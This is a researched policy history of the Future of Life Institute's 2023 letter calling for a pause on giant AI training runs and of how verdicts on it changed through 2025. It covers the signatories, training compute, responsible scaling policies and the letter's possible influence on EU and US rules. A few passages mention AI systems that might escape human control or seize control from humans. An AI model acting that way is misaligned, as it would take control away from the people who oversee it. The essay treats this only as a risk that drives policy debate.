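# How judgments of the 2023 AI pause letter changed, 2023 to 2025

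## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and what would count as success?

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the letter. No laboratory stopped. People have argued ever since about whether the pause letter succeeded, in good part because they measure success differently.

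### The letter and its signatories

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Press coverage increased sharply a week later, when Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, counted more than 1,000 names on the list. FLI had put the text under embargo, but someone shared it on social media early, and pranksters added false names before FLI had proper checks. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on the list and later disappeared. Perrigo found no OpenAI employees among the signatories at that point, but at least four from Google, including three at its laboratory DeepMind.

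FLI's staff wrote the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. Everybody else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. In 2026 its page for the letter showed 31,810, so nearly nine in ten signatures came in the first six weeks.

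### What FLI asked for

In the letter, FLI called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable by outsiders, and should include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium.

The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, overseen by outside auditors. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard for systems that, as FLI said in the same letter, not even their creators could understand or predict. The pause was to last at least six months, and if the safety condition is read strictly, it is hard to see how the laboratories could have met it by September.

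The request covered only frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. FLI did not define "more powerful" in the letter. In the FAQ, it called training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a good proxy for power. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, which it did not specify. Training compute for noteworthy AI systems was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, according to an analysis cited in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. At that rate, compute roughly doubles in six months.

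FLI said in the FAQ that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train the larger models. It was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. FLI also said it took discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power seriously as present harms, but a pause on larger models would not by itself have affected the systems already causing them.

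Alongside the pause FLI wanted developers and policymakers to build a set of institutions much faster than they were doing:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
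- public funding for technical safety research
- well-resourced bodies to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI conceded in the FAQ that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". On 12 April it published a policy brief, *Policymaking In The Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The brief's seven recommendations, listed in *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), mostly repeat the letter's items but do not include a pause. In March FLI had asked for computing power to be tracked, but one of the recommendations is tougher and asks governments to regulate access to it.

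The voluntary pause had to include "all key actors", so a single holdout could defeat it. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made this point within days. Asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai replied that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to do it without governments. FLI also believed that competitive pressure kept the laboratories going, although they would themselves like a pause, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. Pichai and FLI differed over whether the laboratories could make such a commitment on their own. FLI responded to the worry that other countries would catch up in the meantime by saying that six months was too short for that.

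### Four standards of success

The simplest test of success is whether training paused. It is also the easiest to apply, because FLI had asked for a public and verifiable pause. A laboratory that merely had no large training run under way in the spring of 2023 would not count as having paused. The letter failed this test completely. Gizmodo reached the same verdict in an article headlined "Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI? It Didn't Work".

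Others judge the letter by whether it changed public debate. On this view, it worked if it widened the Overton window, the range of positions that people can state in public without ridicule, enough for a respectable scientist or senator to say that AI development should slow down. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the letter, told Analytics India Magazine that the signatories had put the risks on the public agenda, and that the interview itself counted as success.

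Another way to judge the letter's success is to check which of the policies on FLI's list governments adopted. But adoption doesn't show that the letter was the cause. The European Commission, for example, had proposed its AI Act nearly two years before the letter appeared, so the letter may have had no influence on a law passed afterwards.

The last standard, and the hardest to measure, is whether the signatories' credibility suffered. Some critics thought the letter showed poor judgment from the start. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's social effects, said that the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement needed now. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the people now alarmed about artificial general intelligence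 (AI that matches humans at almost any task) belonged to a movement that had hyped it in the first place. The linguist Emily M. Bender, whose work FLI had cited in the letter's first footnote as evidence of the risks, objected in the same article that such people misunderstand how language models work.

On the same facts, the letter can pass one of these tests and fail another. Six months after it was published, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the organisers had "lost that battle" over the pause but might still be winning a longer fight to slow AI down. Both can be true because laboratories can speed up while voters grow more worried, and the speeding up may be part of what worries them.

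The standards can also conflict. A call to halt the world's most advanced training runs attracts more press coverage than a call for better auditing, but it's also far less likely to be accepted. A signatory who answers the charge of failure with "nobody expected a pause" defends the letter by the standard of public debate but loses some credibility, because people may wonder why they should take the next demand literally. Musk, for example, said in June 2023 that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

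### Did FLI redefine success afterwards?

Musk's remark raises the suspicion that the organisers said they wanted a conversation only after they had failed to get a pause. On their own, the September interviews seem to support this. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, said that his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause".

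But Tegmark had said something close to this in April 2023, with five months of the proposed pause still to run, when he responded to European lawmakers who had endorsed the letter's core message. Reuters' *EU lawmakers urges summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) quoted him as saying that "a key goal" was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He added that many people had wanted to discuss these things but had "held back for fear of being seen as paranoid Luddites". Pichai had read the letter the same way in its first week, guessing that the people behind it "intended it as a conversation starter". So the accusation that FLI invented this aim after the six months ran out is false.

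A weaker version of the charge, that the order of FLI's aims changed, holds up better. The letter is a demand, with conditions and a fallback in case the laboratories refuse, and it doesn't present public conversation as its purpose. In the FAQ, dated 31 March, FLI wrote that its "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate, and added further down that the letter could also "help channel the political will" for regulation, so both aims were there from early on. In April the conversation was "a key goal", and by September it was Tegmark's "key goal".

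Some of this mismatch may be innocent. Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and his own views need not match a document that his staff wrote. He also hadn't given up on a pause by September. He told Albergotti that governments should require companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug makers must, and that such rules would lead to a pause on some of the riskiest work. The debate was supposed to produce those rules. Still, readers who had only the letter were right to judge it by whether training stopped.

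### What the signatories expected

The best evidence on what the other signatories wanted comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper two MIT students wrote for a spring course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, and added nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT because those emails were sure to arrive. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (about a quarter), and spoke with 21 signatories in person. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, well before an anniversary might have led signatories to defend the letter in hindsight, though it was already fairly clear by then that the laboratories were not stopping.

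Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and none was strongly confident that it would happen. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected it. Some thought a pause was a good idea, including Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, who called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". Several disliked the text. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

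They wanted attention from different audiences. Reiner hoped the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had governments in mind: "A thousand signatures won’t make a difference. Regulators will." Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

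Those interviewed mostly feared more immediate harms than the loss of control that FLI had warned of, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario. Most raised the loss of jobs, and many spoke of misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, or power concentrating in a few companies. But they largely shared FLI's underlying worry that companies were releasing systems nobody understood. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), compared this unfavourably with civil engineering, where nobody tests a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. Some did give weight to the apocalyptic scenario. James Koppel, a software researcher, held that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4.

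Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is weak, because it is small and consists of people who chose to reply. They also say the letter had more than 50,000 signatures, which is wrong, or at least far from the number on FLI's counter. Neither problem weakens the main finding much. Dozens of early signatories, writing or speaking separately, gave reasons for signing that did not depend on a pause, so it is hard to believe FLI talked them into the idea later.

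The same finding is awkward for the letter's credibility, however. FLI had admitted in the FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", but Vardi, whom it listed among the most prominent, disagreed more than that phrase suggests. Newspapers reported the signatures as support for a pause, while many of the people in this sample signed because they wanted to slow down in some way and get someone in government to take an interest.

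## How did verdicts change as training continued?

The Future of Life Institute never disputed that the pause had failed. Its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, from around September 2023, said that the pause "never materialized" and that the race between AI companies had, if anything, intensified. Since then, people have also begun to argue about whether asking for a pause in 2023 made a later one more or less likely.

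### Six months: plenty of talk and no laws

Eight prominent signatories gave their verdicts in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Stuart Russell had once imagined aliens emailing humanity to say they were on their way, and humanity replying with an out-of-office message. Since the letter, he wrote, humanity and its governments had come back to the office and read the aliens' email. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, had wanted to see how people would respond to the experts' fears. He found that they wanted regulation "even more than I realized".

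Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was much less impressed, and at least as worried as he had been in March. He had seen politicians talk and pose for photographs, "but not enough action". Legislators had passed nothing, no major company had committed to disclosing its training data, and nobody had found a way to stop language models from generating made-up information.

Russell and Marcus agree that governments had started to pay attention but had not yet legislated. Their verdicts differ because Russell judged the letter by that attention and Marcus judged it by results. FLI chose whom to ask, so the eight statements are weak evidence of what the other 30,000 signatories thought, though FLI did publish Marcus's less favorable one.

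Max Tegmark, who said he had never expected an immediate pause, told Albergotti that he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting the conversation. He pointed to Senate hearings and to a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But he was also more frightened, and thought less time remained to act. Leaders of AI companies and fellow researchers had told him that they now expected AI to match human abilities within a year or two, where they had once spoken of decades.

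Anthony Aguirre, the FLI executive director who organised the letter, told Axios in September that the coming British summit on AI safety offered the best chance of "slowing down" AI. Axios called this a subtle reframing of his original goal. That description is only partly fair, because FLI had already named governments as the fallback in the letter. Aguirre dismissed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from companies as "not nearly up to the task", and hoped for American legislation in 2024. In FLI's anniversary statement, he complained that governments had no technical or legal means of stopping AI development if it became dangerous.

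The harshest verdict that month came from Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection. He told Axios that, whatever attention the letter had attracted, its authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. He accused them of "virtue signaling", as if they alone cared about humanity, and concluded, "It hurts the cause." Hoffman had a commercial interest, because Inflection was building large models, and Axios gave no example of a developer the letter had put off. But his point doesn't depend on his motives, because a voluntary pause needs the goodwill of the developers who would have to pause.

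Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, doubted that goodwill would be enough. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he agreed with Pichai that a company gains little by stopping alone. His example was Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, but two years later, he said, they were doing the same thing as OpenAI. He wanted a "pause button" that did not depend on the companies' consent. If Hendrycks is right, the letter's tone mattered less than Hoffman thought, because even developers who fully agreed with the letter would have kept training.

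### Training beyond GPT-4

AI developers kept training large models after the letter. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). It estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that fourteen of the other models used more. Another eight have no estimate, so the true number above GPT-4 may be larger.

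| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |

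Many of these figures are rough. When companies disclose too little for a direct calculation, as they often do, Epoch estimates training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore too close to GPT-4's to show that it used more compute. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It rates its Grok-3 estimate as high-precision, and no plausible error would close the 22-fold gap between Grok-3 and GPT-4. Grok-3 is also the first model in Epoch's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

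Grok-3 came from xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk, the most famous person to sign the letter. Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it that July, with more than two months of the proposed pause still to run.

Musk's remark in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree fits poorly with the idea that he wanted his competitors to stand still while he caught up, since a pause that nobody observes would give him no time. He may have believed, like many founders before him, that he had better compete if others would not stop. Whatever his motive, xAI gave anyone who wanted to call the letter insincere an excellent example, and it probably hurt the letter's credibility more than anything in the text did.

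### One year: Aguirre stops counting on the companies

On 22 March 2024, Aguirre (2024) reviewed the letter's first year in *The Pause Letter*. He wrote that AI companies had admitted the dangers but had "if anything" sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure for still larger models. He welcomed the year's new laws and declarations, but thought the technology had advanced faster than the rules. He wrote that the year had shown "beyond all doubt" that developers cared most about moving fast and staying ahead of competitors, and therefore concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

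This is a change of mind about the companies. In its March 2023 FAQ, FLI described laboratories that would like to pause but could not because of competition. A year later, Aguirre described laboratories that put speed first. "Beyond all doubt" is too strong for the evidence, because a company that wants to stop but fears its competitors will behave much like one that doesn't want to stop. His practical conclusion holds either way, since outside rules would restrain companies that don't want to stop and ease the competitive pressure on those that do.

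Aguirre's demands had also shifted. He called the measures in the letter "more urgent than ever", but he left out the pause when he listed them. He named shared safety protocols, outside audits, regulators with real powers, liability and public money for research. He also tried to make regulation attractive to people who want the technology. He argued that aviation rules had made flying convenient as well as safe, whereas the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor had all but ended the American nuclear industry, and that a comparable accident could do the same to AI.

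### Bengio in 2025

Yoshua Bengio, whom FLI had consulted on the letter, was fairly hopeful six months after it appeared. He wrote that governments had shown "great openness to dialogue" and had to keep acting quickly. By October 2025, when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal, he wanted help from others besides governments. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that he wanted independent third parties to examine the companies' safety methods. He also hoped that businesses buying AI would demand evidence that it was trustworthy, and thought governments should too.

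According to The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns again*, Bengio expected major risks within five to ten years but urged people to prepare in case they came in only three. He said many people inside the companies were worried, but he suspected that working at the frontier gave them an optimistic bias. In June 2025 he had launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build "non-agentic" AI, which does not pursue goals of its own and could help check the safety of big companies' systems.

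Bengio was describing the state of AI, not judging the letter, but the two statements show how his position changed in two years. He still feared much the same thing and held that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. However, he relied less on governments to respond. In 2025 he was appealing to the companies' customers and building an alternative himself, while the American government was removing rules to win the AI race.

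### Was 2023 too early to ask?

Some people who share FLI's fears think the letter asked for the right thing at the wrong time. Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he had not signed it. He did support a later, much shorter statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading laboratories signed that statement.

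Shulman argued that extra time would have been less useful in 2023 than later. He said extra months are most useful when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous and is speeding up its own development. At that stage, it could matter enormously whether developers have six months or two to make a system safe. He also expected far more political will by then, because the evidence would be plain to see.

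He also thought it could leave less room for a pause later. If only the companies most worried about extinction stopped training, the least worried would catch up, and the cautious ones would have less of a lead to give up when a pause mattered more. Shulman saw the same problem between countries, especially because FLI had asked for a halt to training large models but not to building chip factories or server farms. A rival that kept building could end up closer behind, and people cut corners in a close race.

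When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the political downsides of a pause, Shulman agreed that it was a poor use of political capital. He thought it would greatly annoy people who don't share the worry, for a small or uncertain gain in safety. The same political capital could secure work on making AI systems safe, or government supervision of the most advanced projects. But he also thought an early pause was "probably bad on the merits" even if it had no political downsides. The popular summary of his view, that one should save political capital for later, omits this second objection.

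The argument that cautious companies would lose ground applies to a pause by two or three conscientious laboratories, which is the most the letter might realistically have produced, but not to the pause by "all key actors" that FLI requested. Shulman said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

People who campaign for a pause reply that nobody can time such a request. Voters and politicians need years to get used to an idea, they argue, and after a frightening accident will turn to proposals they already know, so asking early builds political capital. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, also rejected the idea that using influence depletes it, in his October 2023 post *RSPs are pauses done right*. He cited research on American presidents which found that winning votes in Congress makes later wins more likely. This gives the letter only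 limited support, because if influence grows with victories, the damaging mistake is to ask publicly for something and not get it.

The journalist Ezra Klein had suggested a way around the problem in July 2023, also on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He did not think telling companies to slow down was "a strong or winning political position". He preferred requiring them to meet a standard before releasing a product, which would slow them down anyway if they didn't yet know how to meet it. Tegmark's comparison with drug makers that September rested on the same idea.

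### The companies' own promises

Hubinger had a different replacement in mind, the responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP is a company's promise to stop training or releasing more capable models if tests show that they have reached a dangerous level and the matching safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had published the first one in September 2023, and Hubinger disclosed that he had helped draft it.

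Hubinger reasoned that anybody who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that this condition could go into a responsible scaling policy. Companies would commit themselves first, and governments would then turn the commitments into law. Once a model might be capable of seizing control from humans, its developer would have to stop unless it could show that it understood the model's inner workings. Companies would accept this more easily than an immediate halt, because they would give up possible future profits rather than present ones. He thought a "pause" was too vague to enact. He exaggerated when he added that nobody liked the six-month proposal, since a few of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did.

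FLI answered that a company that pauses until it considers itself safe still faces the same competitive pressure to avoid pausing and to resume early. FLI wanted developers to prove to outsiders that a larger system was safe before they built it. Aguirre returned to this in his one-year review, writing that even companies that take safety seriously experiment until the danger is evident, "and only then" consider a pause. He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over the cliff.

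By the start of 2025, Hubinger's plan in *RSPs are pauses done right* already looked worse to one reviewer, who saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80% of companies in time, or to get governments to enforce them. The reviewer thought RSPs might still be "pauses done right" if international regulation backed them, but not as voluntary promises. Hubinger could fairly reply that government had always been the second step of his plan.

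Anthropic's original policy, as PC Gamer quoted it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn’t actually help anyone", according to Futurism, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". FLI had predicted almost exactly this.

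Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation, of which competition is only part. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the results fell in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic replaced the promise with nonbinding public goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

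Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and several governments now require developers to publish such frameworks. But publishing a framework is very different from halting when test results require it, and Anthropic gave up its promise to halt before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that many close observers believe the company broke its word. Some now consider such promises worthless. RSPs failed as a substitute for a pause, for much the same reason that the pause itself failed.

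### Developers ask for brakes

Anthropic had changed its mind about pausing alone but remained open to a coordinated pause. It raised the possibility again on 4 June 2026, because AI systems that improve their own successors might escape human control. The Internet Governance Project (2026) was not persuaded, pointing out that AI had spread widely in the three years since FLI's letter and "humans are still around". This is weak evidence against the letter, since FLI had set no date for a catastrophe. In the same article, the project claimed that most people who once warned of extinction had retreated to warning about jobs, but this isn't true of Bengio.

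In July, employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

This is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's fear that the letter had hurt the cause among developers, or with the idea that asking early rules out asking again. It fits Shulman's forecast better, because the new appeals came as AI began to take over AI research, which is when he had expected people to become willing. But waiting also had a downside. According to the employees' letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Aguirre had said in September 2023 that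 such tools were missing.

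## Did the letter shape the EU AI Act, the US executive order and the summits?

Governments did far more than the laboratories in the months after the letter. By the end of 2023, US President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on AI, 28 governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Union had agreed on rules for the most powerful models. It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. In his one-year review, Aguirre wrote both that it "sparked a global debate" and that it "represented the widespread and rapidly growing concern" about AI. Only the first claim describes an effect of the letter, and people who were already worried might have acted without it.

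What matters here is the letter's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened if FLI had never published it. Nobody can rerun 2023, but four questions help:

- Did the people who made the decision cite the letter?
- Does the timing fit?
- Does the measure resemble what FLI asked for?
- What else could have caused it?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain almost everything that the letter could. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) counted articles about AI on 18 popular English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before the launch to 842 in the six months after it. They also read samples of sentences about danger, and found that the share presenting AI as the source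 of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Their second period runs to the end of May 2023 and so includes the letter, which means the averages can't separate the two causes. But coverage had begun to climb four months before FLI published the letter.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular risky uses of AI. The proposal barely mentioned general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks and which 2023 drafts also called foundation models. Lawmakers were unsure whether to include them. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragoş Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act (*In global rush to regulate AI, Europe set to be trailblazer*, Macau Daily Times).

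The member states had started a little earlier, debating how to treat such systems before ChatGPT came out, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. On 7 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the letter, Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Stuart Russell, one of the letter's leading signatories, spoke at a European Parliament event the same day, so he didn't need the letter to be heard in Brussels.

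On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply to the letter, in which they shared some of FLI's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They accepted what they called its core message, which they took to be the need for "significant political attention", but did not support the pause FLI had asked for. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act and called on Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to convene a global summit.

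Hurst, in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, overstates by calling this a formal reply from the European Parliament, since twelve of its 705 members cannot speak for the whole body. But they included both lead negotiators on the Act and eight "shadow rapporteurs", who negotiate for their political groups, and they came from five groups ranging from the Greens to the conservatives. So the pause letter passes the test of citation more clearly here than anywhere else.

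The twelve's wording and the timing give less support to the idea that FLI's letter shaped the Act. The twelve wrote on 17 April that powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them "to pause and reflect" on their work, and they mentioned FLI's letter only afterwards. According to TNW, the parliamentary committee hoped to agree on its position by 26 April, nine days later. A detailed draft had leaked by 27 April, when Pegah Maham of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung described it in a debate with Tegmark, published as *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* The draft would require developers of foundation models to test for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved, and to document the risks they could not remove. Lawmakers are unlikely to have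 started work on all this after 17 April.

The draft resembles FLI's policy list, especially in its use of outside experts. Tegmark argued in the debate that nobody would let a company decide whether its own vaccine was safe. But many other people wanted rules for these models, including some who disliked the letter. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* describes a policy brief that over 50 people and institutions backed. Sarah Myers West, who had called the letter's focus a distraction, helped lead it, as did Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the idea that AI might escape human control. Time reported, citing a transparency group, that Google and Microsoft were arguing against such rules. Their lobbyists held that a general-purpose model becomes dangerous only when somebody applies it to a risky task.

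FLI had also been lobbying on the Act for years before the letter. Mark Brakel, its director of policy, told Hurst that it had wanted the Act to cover GPT-type systems "from the very beginning", when the model in question was GPT-3. It kept lobbying after the letter, and its *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), written for the final negotiations, made recommendations on foundation models and third-party assessment. FLI may well have influenced the Act, but its ordinary lobbying would explain that at least as well as the letter does.

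Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The preliminary deal, reached that December, would require all developers of general-purpose models to meet basic transparency requirements, with an exception for free, open-source models (Deutsch, 2023, *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT*). The final Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

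The letter's best claim to have shaped the Act concerns this stricter tier. FLI had suggested a compute threshold in its FAQ, and the EU's threshold falls just below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The Act therefore covers GPT-4 as well as the larger models FLI was worried about. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting team, said the whole general-purpose chapter "would never have existed" without ChatGPT. But TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, which quotes him, adds that FLI's letter and Biden's executive order prompted the EU to include systemic risk.

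That last claim is the magazine writer's, not a quotation from Mazzini. But he did mention the letter critically in a 2025 interview with a Swiss newspaper. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said ChatGPT's arrival had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". The blog's account of the interview lists the letter alongside a 2023 speech in which von der Leyen warned of human extinction. Lawmakers then added a new section to a nearly finished law. Mazzini thinks they should have started a separate, more careful process, which would mean the letter helped to make the law worse.

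The EU would almost certainly have regulated general-purpose models without the letter. The letter may have made lawmakers more willing to single out the most powerful models, but there is little evidence that it did. They could also have taken the idea of a compute threshold from Biden, who had adopted one less than six weeks before the EU's deal.

### Biden's executive order

Hurst reports that the letter was cited at a US Senate hearing. In the official record of the best-known hearing, held on 16 May 2023, none of the opening statements mentions it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened with a recording of his voice, cloned by software, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. His "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment, and he and his colleagues kept returning to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Senator Josh Hawley said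 they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

FLI and its allies did have access to senators. Blumenthal entered an FLI memorandum into the record, along with nine other submissions, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was one of the three witnesses in May. Yoshua Bengio and Russell testified in July, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But senators also heard a proposal quite close to FLI's from Sam Altman, the head of the company whose training FLI most wanted to stop. He testified in May too, and suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities".

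Congress passed no such law. Biden instead issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, which required developers to report to the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, they had to disclose their training plans, security measures, model ownership and safety test results. Companies with large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

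The US executive order closely resembled FLI's policy requests. It dealt with government tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and with watermarks on AI-generated material. But FLI wanted training to stop at GPT-4's level, whereas under the order a developer could use nearly five times GPT-4's estimated training compute before it had to report anything, and above that it only had to report.

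The people behind the US executive order say it had causes other than the letter. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who led the work, gave two interviews for Politico's profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. In the spring of 2023 he had met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and Harris's colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. They warned him that AI would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting hardened his views and that voice cloning kept him up at night. Harris had also signed the pause letter, but he had little need of the letter to reach Reed, who had helped set up the Center in 2018.

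Reed also said that Biden had been moved by seeing fake images of himself and his dog, hearing cloned voices, and watching the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film, according to Hagy and Jones (2023) in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, had shown him the technology on a laptop in March 2023. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, traces the order to that demonstration and writes that it all happened "because ChatGPT had stunned the world".

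None of the officials quoted in these accounts credits the letter. Officials' silence is usually weak evidence, because they like to present their policies as their own idea. But Reed credited outsiders, including Tom Cruise, so he would probably have mentioned the letter if it had strongly influenced the White House.

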